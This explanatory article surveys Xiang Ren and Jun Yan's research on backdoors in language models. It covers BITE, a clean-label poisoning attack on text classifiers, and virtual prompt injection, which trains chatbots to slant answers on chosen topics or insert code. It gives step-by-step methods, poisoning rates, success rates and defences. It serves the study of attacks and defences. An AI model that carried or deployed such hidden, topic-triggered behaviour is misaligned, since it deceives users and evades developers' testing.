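# Xiang Ren's research on backdoor attacks against language models

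## Backdoors, poisoned training data and Ren's part in the research

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only on certain inputs. On all other inputs, the model works as its developer intended. The feature of an input that sets off the backdoor is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a style of writing or a topic. Xiang Ren, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), has worked with his former doctoral student Jun Yan and others to study how an attacker can plant backdoors in language models (programs that classify or write text) by tampering with a few of their training examples.

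Two studies make up most of this work. In *BITE*, Yan, Gupta and Ren (2023) attacked text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative", with a backdoor spread over many ordinary words. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) steered the answers of instruction-following models, the kind behind chatbots, on a topic of the attacker's choice.

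### How a backdoor works

To build a phishing filter, a developer trains a model on thousands of emails, each labeled as phishing or legitimate. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. In the process, the model learns whatever text features tend to accompany each label, such as password requests in phishing emails. Training does not distinguish features that bear on whether an email is phishing from features that merely happen to appear with one label.

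An attacker can exploit this. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in the training data almost only in emails labeled "legitimate". The filter then learns the phrase as a sign of legitimacy, and if the link is strong enough, the phrase outweighs everything else in an email. The deployed filter still catches ordinary phishing, but anyone who knows the phrase can add it to a phishing email and get the email through. Yan, Gupta and Ren cite phishing filters as one case where a backdoor could do serious damage. Another is software that predicts stock prices from the news.

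They also put the attacker's aim into two conditions. Let $x$ be a text with the correct label $y$, and let $T$ be a procedure that rewrites any text so that it contains the trigger. The backdoored model $M_b$ should satisfy

$$M_b(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad M_b(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}},$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker wants, here "legitimate". A developer can check the left-hand condition by running the filter on a set of emails with known labels. Checking the right-hand one would take knowledge of $T$, which only the attacker has. This is why a backdoored model can pass its tests.

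### How poisoned data reaches a developer

In both studies, the attacker can only poison the training data, which means adding or altering examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The attacker has no control over how the developer trains the model.

That is feasible because developers rarely write all their training data themselves. Yan, Gupta and Ren point to dataset hubs, which are public websites where people share collections of examples, and to text that users write on sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. Models that follow instructions need pairs of requests and good responses, which cost more to produce, and developers often save money by hiring outside annotators or downloading a public collection. Yan, Yadav and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could exploit this. The attacker can publish a poisoned dataset and promote it until a developer adopts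 it, or sell annotation services and mix poisoned examples in with the good ones.

These routes give the attacker different amounts of control. Someone who posts poisoned tweets chooses the words but usually not the label, which an annotator adds later. The annotator, or the publisher of a finished dataset, can set both the words and the label.

In arguing that such attacks are likely, the two papers rely mainly on developers' habits. Yan, Yadav and colleagues add that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists data poisoning among the top threats to language-model applications. These arguments concern the opportunity for attacks and don't measure how often they happen.

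### Attacks on a finished model

Most other well-known attacks on language models happen when the model is already in use. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered until a finished model gets it wrong. For instance, a phisher might swap words in an email one at a time until the filter lets it pass. The phisher has to search for a weakness that the filter acquired by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and knows in advance what will trigger it. The two kinds of attack can still share tools. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) carried out both with software that rewrites text in another style.

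Prompt injection is an attack on models that follow instructions. In the direct form, a user types something that makes the model misbehave, such as a "jailbreak" that gets around its safety rules. In the indirect form, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will later read, such as a document it retrieves while answering someone else's question. In both forms, the malicious text has to be in the model's input, so a developer who checks the logs may find it.

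A poisoned model of the kind that Yan, Yadav and colleagues describe needs no injected text, because an ordinary user's question on the chosen topic triggers the backdoor. They consider this worse than direct injection because it reaches well-meaning users, who far outnumber the people trying to misuse a model. Some other backdoors still require the attacker to add text. The phisher with a secret phrase, for example, has to write it into each email.

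Poisoning also has a drawback for the attacker, who must do the work before training without being sure that the developer will collect the data or keep it after cleaning.

### Measuring an attack

An invented example can illustrate four terms that recur in this research. Suppose the developer trains the phishing filter on 10,000 emails, half of them phishing, and an attacker has added the secret phrase to 100 of the legitimate emails.

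The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The attacker left the label "legitimate" on those 100 emails, and it is still correct because adding an odd phrase to an innocent email doesn't make it malicious. This is called clean-label poisoning because the attacker changes the text of the examples but their labels remain correct.

The developer now tests the filter on 1,000 new emails, 500 of each kind and none with the phrase. It sorts 970 correctly, so its clean accuracy, meaning the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, is 97%. If a filter trained on untouched data would also have scored about 97%, this result gives the developer no reason to worry.

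The attacker adds the phrase to the 500 phishing emails in the test set, and the filter passes 450 of them as legitimate. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger, from classes other than the attacker's, that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Here it is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Legitimate emails aren't counted because the filter should pass them anyway.

A model's ordinary mistakes can count toward an attack's success rate. If the filter already missed 15 of the 500 phishing emails before anyone added the phrase, an attack that did nothing would score 3%. This baseline is higher on harder tasks, where even a clean model makes many mistakes, so an attack success rate means little without the clean model's rate for comparison.

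Much of the field instead uses poisoned examples with wrong labels. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, a November 2026 paper on defences, still builds its test cases this way, inserting triggers into 10% of the examples outside the attacker's class and changing their labels to that class. In the email case, this would mean adding the phrase to phishing emails and marking them "legitimate". This teaches the model the trigger very efficiently, because the phrase is the only thing in such an email that accounts for its label. It is also easy to catch, because anyone who reads the email can see that the label is wrong. A developer who has the data relabelled removes the poison without knowing it was there.

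Clean-label poisoning passes both checks, which is why Yan, Gupta and Ren chose it. It is less effective because the attacker can poison only examples that already belong to the target class. Those examples contain plenty of genuine evidence for their label, so the model relies less on the trigger. Success rates from the two settings therefore aren't directly comparable. *BITE*'s main experiments use a poisoning rate of only 1%, which is about 69 of the 6,920 training examples in SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

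### Attacks on text before 2022

The first backdoor attacks on text classifiers inserted a fixed trigger. In the BadNets attack, named after work from 2017, the trigger is a rare string of letters that the attacker can insert anywhere in a text. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) gives "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq" as examples. Another attack inserts a whole phrase, such as "I watch this 3D movie" in film reviews or "I read this comment" in a set of online posts.

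These attacks worked very well, because a fixed string that appears nowhere else is about the easiest pattern for a model to learn. Yan, Gupta and Ren left them out of their comparison because they reach the maximum success rate without any attempt at stealth. The attacks' weakness was that their triggers were easy to notice, such as a stray "cf" in the middle of a sentence or a remark about a 3D film in a review of something else. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) observed in *Hidden Killer* that almost all earlier attacks on text added extra content of this sort, and that defenders could easily detect and block them.

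*Hidden Killer* therefore used sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing program rewrites each chosen text to fit a pattern that is rare in the data, in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the subject and predicate. "The film bored me" might become "When I watched the film, it bored me." The meaning stays roughly the same, and there is no out-of-place word to spot. A few months later, *Mind the Style of Text!* similarly used style as the trigger, with texts that read like the Bible or poetry.

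*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the style attack as having a success rate above 90% and strong resistance to defences such as ONION, which finds and deletes words that don't fit their sentence. This resistance makes sense because the attacker rewrites the entire sentence, so no single word stands out.

Yan, Gupta and Ren thought less of both attacks. They judged stealth from the position of a developer who reads some of the training and test data. By that standard the rare sentence structure fails, because it is imposed on every text, even one as short as "Avoid this film", whether or not the result sounds natural. The style attack produced more natural sentences but, in their view, controlled the model too weakly. Its success rate had been above 90%, but they allowed the attacker only 1% of the data and no changes to labels, and an attack that does well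 under easier conditions may do much worse under those.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* tests its defences on both attacks, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses the rare sentence structure along with the two older insertion attacks. Much of the evidence for defences published in 2025 and 2026 therefore still comes from attacks that date from 2021 or earlier.

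### Ren, Yan and their papers

Ren also goes by the name Sean Ren. USC's *Faculty Directory* lists him as associate professor of computer science and holder of the Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair. He heads the university's Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Research Lab and leads a research team at its Information Sciences Institute, according to USC's *Sean (Xiang) Ren, Ph.D*. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and then spent a year at Stanford. Backdoors are one of several topics he researches. In an interview for *Tech Optimist Episode #47*, a podcast from Alumni Ventures, one of his investors, he said his group at USC works on user privacy, customising models with local data, and explaining to users how an AI system reaches its decisions. Since 2023 he has also run Sahara AI, a company he co-founded, which builds a blockchain platform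 for recording who owns and contributed to datasets and models.

Yan was Ren's doctoral student at USC from 2019 to 2024 and is now a senior research scientist at Google. He is the first author of all three of their papers on backdoors. Before USC he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing under Zhiyuan Liu, who co-wrote *Hidden Killer* and *Mind the Style of Text!*, the papers on the two attacks that Yan set out to beat in *BITE*.

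*BITE* began in 2022 as *Textual backdoor attacks with iterative trigger injection*. Yan and Ren wrote it with Vansh Gupta of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. They presented it at a workshop on backdoors at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and published it in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto.

The paper on virtual prompt injection followed as a preprint within months and appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, the North American counterpart of the ACL meeting, in Mexico City. The project was larger and had more industry involvement. Yan did the work during an internship at Samsung Research America, and six of the nine authors were Samsung researchers.

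The third paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, is about detecting backdoored models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that detection tools do well on standard benchmarks but become much less reliable when the attacker trains the model more or less intensively than usual. The paper's first version dates from August 2024, and they presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences, in Suzhou, China.

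## BITE: a backdoor spread over many ordinary words

In any collection of labelled texts, some common words happen to appear more often under one label than another. In SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, "also" appears in 67 positive training sentences and 27 negative ones, although the word has no bearing on whether a film is good. A classifier trained on this data is likely to treat "also" as slight evidence of a positive review.

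BITE ("backdoor attack with iterative trigger injection") strengthens chance links like this one. Earlier attacks relied on a single odd trigger, such as a stray "cf". Yan, Gupta and Ren instead added many ordinary words, such as "also", "perhaps" and "yet", to sentences that were already positive, so that a model would learn each word as a sign of a positive review. To make the model label a negative review as positive, the attacker rewrites it to include as many of these words as fit.

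Using many words helps the attacker. A sentence may have no natural place for "perhaps", but one of the other words will usually fit. When several fit, their effects on the model add up.

### Measuring a word's link with a label

To choose the words, the attacker needs to know how strongly each one is tied to the target label. Yan, Gupta and Ren measured this with the z-score, which shows how far a word's link with a label departs from chance:

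$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

Here $f$ is the number of training sentences that contain the word, $p$ is the share of those sentences that have the target label, and $p_0$ is the share of all training sentences that have it. For a word with no link to the label, $p$ should be close to $p_0$. The denominator is the standard deviation of $p$ for such a word, or roughly how far $p$ tends to stray by chance. It shrinks as $f$ grows, because a lopsided split is less likely to be chance in 200 sentences than in ten. A positive z-score means the word appears more often with the target label than expected. About one unlinked word in 740 would score above 3 by chance.

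In a programming notebook, Christopher Potts counts 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative sentences in SST-2's training set of 6,920. With "positive" as the target label, $p_0$ is 3,610/6,920, or about 0.522. The attack doesn't change $p_0$, because the attacker rewrites existing sentences without changing their labels.

Before poisoning, "perhaps" appeared in 4 positive and 7 negative sentences, so it leaned slightly towards the negative:

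$$z = \frac{4/11 - 0.522}{\sqrt{0.522 \times 0.478/11}} \approx \frac{-0.158}{0.151} \approx -1.0$$

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack added the word 137 times to positive sentences, which brought the split to 141 and 7:

$$z = \frac{141/148 - 0.522}{\sqrt{0.522 \times 0.478/148}} \approx \frac{0.431}{0.041} \approx 10.5$$

The table shows the same change for the five words with the highest final scores. The scores before poisoning can be calculated from the word counts in the paper.

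| Word | Positive sentences before | Added to positive sentences | Negative sentences | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 67 | 124 | 27 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| perhaps | 4 | 137 | 7 | −1.0 | 10.5 |
| surprisingly | 30 | 112 | 11 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| yet | 39 | 143 | 27 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| somewhat | 15 | 86 | 1 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker poisons 346 sentences. These five words account for 602 of the added words, an average of nearly two per poisoned sentence. All five are adverbs, which fit into most sentences without sounding wrong. An existing link to the target label helps the attacker, as with "also", but a word like "perhaps" can work without one if it fits in enough places.

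### Choosing the words and placing them

The attacker picks some sentences of the target class and edits them over many rounds. In each round, a masked language model, a program trained to guess missing words from context, lists words that could plausibly replace a word in each sentence or be inserted between two words. The attacker discards any change that alters the sentence's meaning too much, as judged by a second program, and limits the number of changes to each sentence.

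From this list, the attacker calculates the highest z-score each word could reach. Sentences outside the target class stay as they are, so a word's count there is fixed, and its score is highest if the attacker makes every listed change that introduces it. The attacker makes those changes for the word with the highest possible score, sets that word aside so that later rounds can't overwrite it, and draws up a new list from the updated sentences. The process stops when no remaining word can reach a positive score.

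On SST-2 at 5% poisoning, this produced a list of 6,390 trigger words, but a small number of high-scoring words account for most of the backdoor's effect. "Master" and "writer" are near the bottom of the list, each with 11 positive and 10 negative sentences and no additions. They are included only because 11 out of 21 is slightly above $p_0$.

To use the backdoor, the attacker goes down the list from the strongest word to the weakest and adds each one that fits. In an example from the paper, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film". The attacker skipped "and" and "even", which came before "film" on the list, because neither fit naturally in the sentence. Rewriting takes about 1.3 seconds per sentence.

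### Success rates

Yan, Gupta and Ren tested BITE on four datasets with BERT-Base, a small language model that developers often adapt for classification. The target labels were "positive" for film reviews in SST-2, "clean" for forum posts in HateSpeech, "anger" for tweets sorted by emotion, and "abbreviation" for questions in TREC, which fall into six types. The attacker could poison 1% of the training data. For comparison, the researchers also ran the two earlier attacks that use Biblical style and a rare sentence structure as triggers. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

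| Attack | SST-2 | HateSpeech | Tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 17.0 | 55.3 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Sentence structure | 30.9 | 78.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| BITE, attacker sees only their own data | 32.3 | 63.3 | 30.9 | 57.7 |
| BITE, attacker sees the whole training set | 62.8 | 79.1 | 47.6 | 60.2 |

With access to the whole training set, BITE roughly doubled the success rate of the sentence-structure attack on SST-2 and TREC. On HateSpeech it led by 0.8 points, well within the margins of error reported for the two results (2.0 and 3.4 points). Clean accuracy did not reveal the attack on any dataset. The largest drop was 0.2 points, and on SST-2 accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 91.3% for a model trained on untouched data. A larger version of BERT was about as vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 61.3% on SST-2.

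BITE's advantage is greatest when the attacker can poison very little of the training data. As the poisoning rate on SST-2 increased from 1% to 5%, BITE's success rate rose only from 62.8% to 66.2%, while the sentence-structure attack's rose from 30.9% to 49.9%. Yan, Gupta and Ren attribute this to links already in the data before poisoning, which an attack with an entirely new trigger can't use.

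The attack is much weaker when the attacker sees only the sentences they contribute, as when someone posts tweets hoping a developer will collect them. This attacker can't compute z-scores, which require word counts from the whole training set, so the authors instead chose words by how often each could appear in the attacker's own sentences. The success rate on SST-2 fell to 32.3%, about the same as the sentence-structure attack's, and on two of the other datasets it was lower than that attack's. TREC was the exception, with a drop of only 2.5 points. The authors suggest that an attacker could estimate word counts from a similar public dataset, but they didn't test this.

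Some of the successes may also owe little to the backdoor. An attack only counts if the rewritten sentence still deserves its original label, and human annotators agreed with that label for 78% of 60 rewritten test sentences. In one of the paper's examples, "A trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" became "A very trashy, exploitative, and deeply emotionally charged film". The paper counts this as still negative, but the rewrite replaces "thoroughly unpleasant" with something close to praise, so even a clean model might be less confident that it is negative. The paper gives no success rate for a clean model on the rewritten sentences, which would have shown how much the poison contributed. This omission matters most for HateSpeech, where all three attacks did unusually well, perhaps because a clean model already classifies many hateful posts as harmless. The comparison between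 attacks is sounder. The sentence-structure attack preserved the label only 62% of the time and the style attack 80%, so changed meanings don't explain BITE's lead.

### How noticeable the poison is

The authors also measured how easily people reading the data could notice the poisoned sentences. They mixed 50 poisoned sentences with 150 ordinary ones and asked five crowd workers to pick out those that a machine had edited. They scored the workers' majority verdicts from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score roughly 0.5, and a lower score is better for the attacker. The style attack scored 0.57, BITE 0.61 and the sentence-structure attack 0.71.

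The style attack also scored highest on naturalness. An automatic grammar checker accepted 79% of its sentences, against 60% for BITE and 39% for the sentence-structure attack. BITE preserved meaning best, with an average human rating of 2.21 out of 3, against 2.11 for the style attack. BITE is therefore the most effective of the three attacks but not the best hidden. An attacker can make it more effective by allowing more changes per sentence, or better hidden by allowing fewer.

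The naturalness figures deserve less trust than the human ones, because *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) found that six automatic measures of text quality often conflicted with the judgements of human annotators. The paper also points out that Yan, Gupta and Ren's evaluation didn't cover attacks that use recent large language models to write the poison. In the paper's own attack of this kind, a language model rewrites sentences to show one small feature of style, such as informal internet slang. Annotators failed to spot 64% of these poisoned texts, compared with 38% for the sentence-structure attack.

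With 5% of SST-2 poisoned and all labels correct, You and Lowd's attack succeeded 97% of the time. BITE succeeded 66% of the time at the same poisoning rate. The gap may partly reflect the different test set-ups, since the sentence-structure attack also did better in You and Lowd's tests (81%) than in Yan, Gupta and Ren's (50%).

### DeBITE and other defences

Yan, Gupta and Ren also propose a defence, DeBITE, which uses the z-score to look for poison. It computes every word's z-score for each label and deletes from the training set every word that scores above 3 for any label. The developer then trains the model on the remaining text.

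This removes harmless words along with the trigger words. "Also" and "somewhat" score above 3 in SST-2 even before an attack, and words that express an opinion will often score above 3 too. The authors chose the threshold by how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose. In the BITE test the loss was 0.9 points, so the model could evidently classify clean text nearly as well with the remaining words.

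They compared DeBITE with five existing defences, which work as follows:

- ONION deletes words from incoming texts if they seem out of place to a language model.
- STRIP and RAP change words in an incoming text and check how the model's prediction responds. If it hardly moves, a trigger may be holding it in place, and they reject the text.
- CUBE looks for training examples whose internal representation in the model is unusual, and removes them.
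- BKI finds words that weigh heavily in the model's predictions and removes training examples that contain them.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent on SST-2, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Defence | Style | Sentence structure | BITE | Clean accuracy under BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 | 91.7 |
| ONION | 35.8 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 88.4 |
| STRIP | 30.7 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.5 |
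| RAP | 26.7 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 87.8 |
| CUBE | 31.5 | 49.9 | 66.2 | 91.7 |
| BKI | 27.8 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 91.5 |
| DeBITE | 27.9 | 33.9 | 56.7 | 90.8 |

In the abstract, Yan, Gupta and Ren write that DeBITE "outperforms existing methods in defending against BITE and generalizes well" to other attacks. DeBITE did outperform the other defences against BITE, but only because they did so badly. BITE still succeeded more than half the time against DeBITE. The evidence that DeBITE generalizes well comes mainly from the sentence-structure attack, whose success fell by about a third. RAP and BKI did slightly better than DeBITE against the style attack. The authors call the remaining success rates "non-negligible" and ask for stronger defences.

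DeBITE probably does so little against BITE because the attack can use thousands of words. Deleting those that score above the threshold leaves many that score somewhat below it, all of them still associated with the target label. The BITE paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about DeBITE and keeps every word's score under 3.

CUBE is good at catching poison with wrong labels, but it had no effect on any of the three attacks. Yan, Gupta and Ren say the probable reason is that a positive review with "perhaps" added is still positive, so its representation sits among those of other positive reviews. The representation of a negative review that an attacker has marked "positive" stands out because the review resembles neither the real positive reviews nor the other negative ones. ONION has a similar problem with BITE because a language model chose the added words for how well they fit.

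STRIP also did poorly in more recent tests. In *DUP*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Hu, Ding and colleagues tried it on SST-2 against four older attacks, using four models. STRIP averaged 52% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Their own detector, which tracks how a text's representation changes across the model's layers, averaged 97%, but on BERT it missed 44% of the texts with the rare sentence structure. They didn't test BITE, and they poisoned 20% of the training data, 20 times the rate in BITE's main experiments.

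Other researchers have searched for poison by counting words. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) applies z-scores to three older attacks, which use rare words, an inserted sentence and the rare sentence structure. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) report that word frequencies worked well for finding the trigger in poisoned reviews. Their trigger was a fixed phrase, "tell me seriously". With it at the end of 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but only 21% of the time when they tested the model with "seriously" alone. A developer who finds a phrase like this and deletes part of it has removed most of the backdoor. BITE has no single phrase to find, so success against fixed triggers is weak evidence that word counts would stop it.

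### Longer texts and stronger rivals

Yan, Gupta and Ren name several limits of their study. They tested only the classification of single short sentences, averaging 10 to 20 words, in datasets of a few thousand examples. Their main method requires the training set's word counts. They also acknowledge that a developer might detect BITE by studying the data's word statistics or running a backdoor detector on the finished model. Yan, Mo and colleagues later found a weakness in such detectors, but a BITE attacker can't exploit it because doing so requires control over the training.

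Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, later tested BITE on longer texts. They poisoned 2% of a training set of 22,500 IMDB reviews, which average 234 words. On BERT, BITE succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% on the shorter texts of SST-2 in the same study. On an LSTM, an older and simpler kind of model, it succeeded only 38.8% of the time on IMDB.

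Kirci and Gursoy's main finding is that clean-label attacks succeed more often when the attacker poisons the least typical examples of the target class, instead of picking examples of that class at random as earlier attacks usually did. They first trained a model of their own on the data and used it to identify the least typical examples. In a positive review that reads like a negative one, the trigger is the best clue to the label, so the attacked model learns to rely on it. Across 48 combinations of attack, dataset and model, choosing examples this way raised the average success rate from 42% to 68%.

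With this selection, the best of four older attacks beat BITE in every comparison. On SST-2 with BERT, it reached 99.5% and BITE reached 62.4%. But that attack inserts rare strings such as "cf", which BITE was meant to avoid. How BITE compares with the two attacks that have less obvious triggers depends on the length of the text. On IMDB with BERT, the style attack reached 99.0% and the sentence-structure attack 95.3%, both well above BITE. On SST-2 they reached 30.7% and 55.3%, both below BITE, and on HateSpeech both stayed below 40% while BITE reached 84.8%.

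## Virtual prompt injection: steering a model's answers on one topic

BITE makes a classifier pick the wrong label. A chatbot writes whole answers, so an attacker who poisons its training data can aim for a subtler effect, such as a slant in whatever it writes about one politician. Yan and colleagues call their version of this attack virtual prompt injection, in which the backdoored model answers as if the user's request contained an extra instruction.

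In the main example, the extra instruction is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user asks the model to analyse Biden's health care plan, it answers as a clean model would if the user had added that instruction. It answers normally on other subjects. The user typed nothing unusual and has no reason to suspect the answer.

### The definition

The unseen instruction is the virtual prompt, and the kind of request on which it takes effect is the trigger scenario. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible requests, $\mathcal{X}_t$ the requests that fit the trigger scenario, and $p$ the virtual prompt. Write $x \oplus p$ for the request $x$ with $p$ added to it. The backdoored model $M$ should then behave as follows:

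$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p, & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody can list every possible request about Biden, so the attacker defines the set $\mathcal{X}_t$ with a description such as "discussing Joe Biden". The model has to learn from examples which requests belong to it.

Most backdoor attacks are triggered by something added to the input, like a stray "cf", but this one is triggered by the subject of the request. Yan and colleagues therefore note that their attack is strictly speaking "targeted poisoning", and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. A developer could set off the backdoor by asking about Biden, without knowing any secret, but would first have to think of checking that topic.

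The request doesn't have to name the target. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes backdoors of this type in a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. In one example, a user asks what "gigafactories" are and why Tesla relies on them, and the model responds by criticising the company's owner.

### How the poisoned examples work

The attack targets instruction tuning, which further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses. This turns a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks.

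The attacker collects varied, ordinary questions on the chosen topic and has a capable language model answer each one with the virtual prompt attached. The attacker then deletes the virtual prompt and keeps the original question with the slanted answer. If $t_i$ is a question and $M^*$ is the model that writes the answers, each poisoned example is the pair

$$(t_i,\; M^*(t_i \oplus p)).$$

A model trained on many such pairs, in which neutral questions about Biden get negative answers, learns to follow the instruction that would explain the mismatch. Searching the data for a suspicious command won't find one, because the examples contain neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the trigger scenario. The paper's main defence is designed to detect the mismatch between question and answer, which remains in the data.

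A developer could also use the method deliberately. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour one view could add a written instruction to every conversation, but such instructions appear in logs, and users can sometimes extract them. Yan and colleagues point out that training the slant into the model avoids both risks.

### Negative answers on three topics

In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model made by instruction-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones, using the same OpenAI model to write the answers. They trained a separate model for each of three topics: Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The virtual prompt was an instruction to express "subtly more" negative sentiment where appropriate.

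They then asked each model 200 new questions on the topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of every answer from −5 to +5. Any score below zero counted as negative. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Clean Alpaca, instruction typed openly | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca with extra unslanted examples on the topic | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
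| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca poisoned with virtual prompt injection | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| text-davinci-003, instruction typed openly | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

Poisoning the training data worked better than putting the instruction in clean Alpaca's prompt, which produced 11% negative answers on Biden. Alpaca 7B is small and follows an instruction to be subtly negative rather poorly. The poisoned answers came from a stronger model that follows the instruction well, and Alpaca learned to imitate them. On all three topics, the poisoned model's rate of negative answers was within five percentage points of the stronger model's.

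AutoPoison, an attack developed by other researchers at about the same time, also trains a model on answers written under a hidden instruction. It attaches the instruction to randomly chosen requests, most of which give the model no reason to mention Biden. Its rate was much lower, at 10.5%, which shows that poisoning questions on the topic itself is more effective. A model trained on unslanted answers to the extra questions stayed close to clean Alpaca, so the questions alone did not cause the effect.

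Abortion was the hardest topic to steer and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on far more text about abortion before instruction tuning, so a few hundred examples had more to override. This is a guess, since they tested only three topics.

Many of the negative answers were mild. Asked about Biden's stance on gun violence, the poisoned model listed several of his proposals, then added that many critics thought them insufficient and that Biden had not done enough. ChatGPT scored this answer at −2 and the clean model's approving answer at +4. The 44.5% therefore measures how often the answers lean against Biden but gives little indication of how strongly. It is also unlikely to approach 100%, because some test questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for a slant.

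### Would anyone notice?

GPT-4 graded answer quality from 1 to 10. On 218 general requests, the model with the Biden backdoor scored 5.0 and clean Alpaca scored 5.1, so routine testing would not reveal the attack. Quality fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 on OpenAI, and from 7.4 to 6.4 on abortion. The slant itself probably caused most of the drop, since text-davinci-003's score fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, when the researchers openly asked it to be negative about Biden.

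A developer who graded answers on the targeted topic would therefore have a warning. It is less clear whether users would notice. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and judged that people would find the bias hard to identify without outside sources, but they didn't test this with readers.

The slant also barely spread to related topics. Negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% on Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% on Donald Trump. The researchers tested nine related topics for each target, and only one of the 27 rose by more than three points: DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI, went from 6.2% to 11.5% in the model trained on poisoned data about OpenAI. A developer who checked for political bias with questions about other politicians would have found almost no sign of the attack.

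### Positive slants and inserted code

Yan and colleagues also trained models to be more positive about the same topics. Positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93.0% on Biden, from 82.0% to 97.0% on OpenAI, and from 35.5% to 73.0% on abortion. The first two increases are small because clean Alpaca was already positive most of the time.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between negative and positive steering in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, which applied virtual prompt injection to Llama-2-7B-chat on the original three topics. A judge model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. With 5% of the training data poisoned, negative steering raised the score to 0.45 on Biden, 0.51 on OpenAI and 0.25 on abortion, while positive steering lowered it only to 0.10 or 0.11. Das and colleagues conclude that positive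 slants are harder to train, but their scale may miss part of the effect because it measures only negativity, so a neutral answer and a strongly positive one can both score near zero.

In the third kind of test, the trigger scenario was any request for Python code, and the virtual prompt told the model to insert a harmless line that prints "pwned!". The line stood in for the malicious code a real attacker might want. With 1% of the data poisoned, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 standard programming problems, compared with 6.1% when the researchers typed the instruction openly and none under AutoPoison. It also appeared in 3.0% of answers about Java. The poisoned model solved slightly more of the problems than the clean one (12.8% against 9.8%), so the backdoor did not damage its coding ability.

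The poisoned model inserted the line of code much less often than the stronger text-davinci-003, which did so 95.7% of the time when asked openly. Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because the line was unrelated to the user's request and could appear anywhere in the program, and because the test problems had a different format from the training examples.

The same technique can also be useful. Alpaca's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5% with "Let's think step by step" as the virtual prompt for reasoning tasks.

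### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to slant the answers on Biden. With 26 examples, or 0.05% of the data, 26% of the answers were negative. That share rose to 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 260, but did not rise further with 520. Das and colleagues report that most of the attacks they tested generally grew stronger with more poisoned data, but their scores for virtual prompt injection show no clear rise. For negative steering on Biden, the score was 0.45 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.44 with 100%.

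Alpaca's original data hardly covers Biden, which may be one reason so little poison was enough. Only seven of its 52,000 examples mention him, so 26 poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones on that topic by nearly four to one. Python appears in 131 of the original examples, and code insertion began to work only at about 260 poisoned examples, where the inserted line appeared in 17.1% of answers. The authors attribute this difference to the line being harder to learn, but their tests of adding clean examples on the same topic suggest that coverage matters too.

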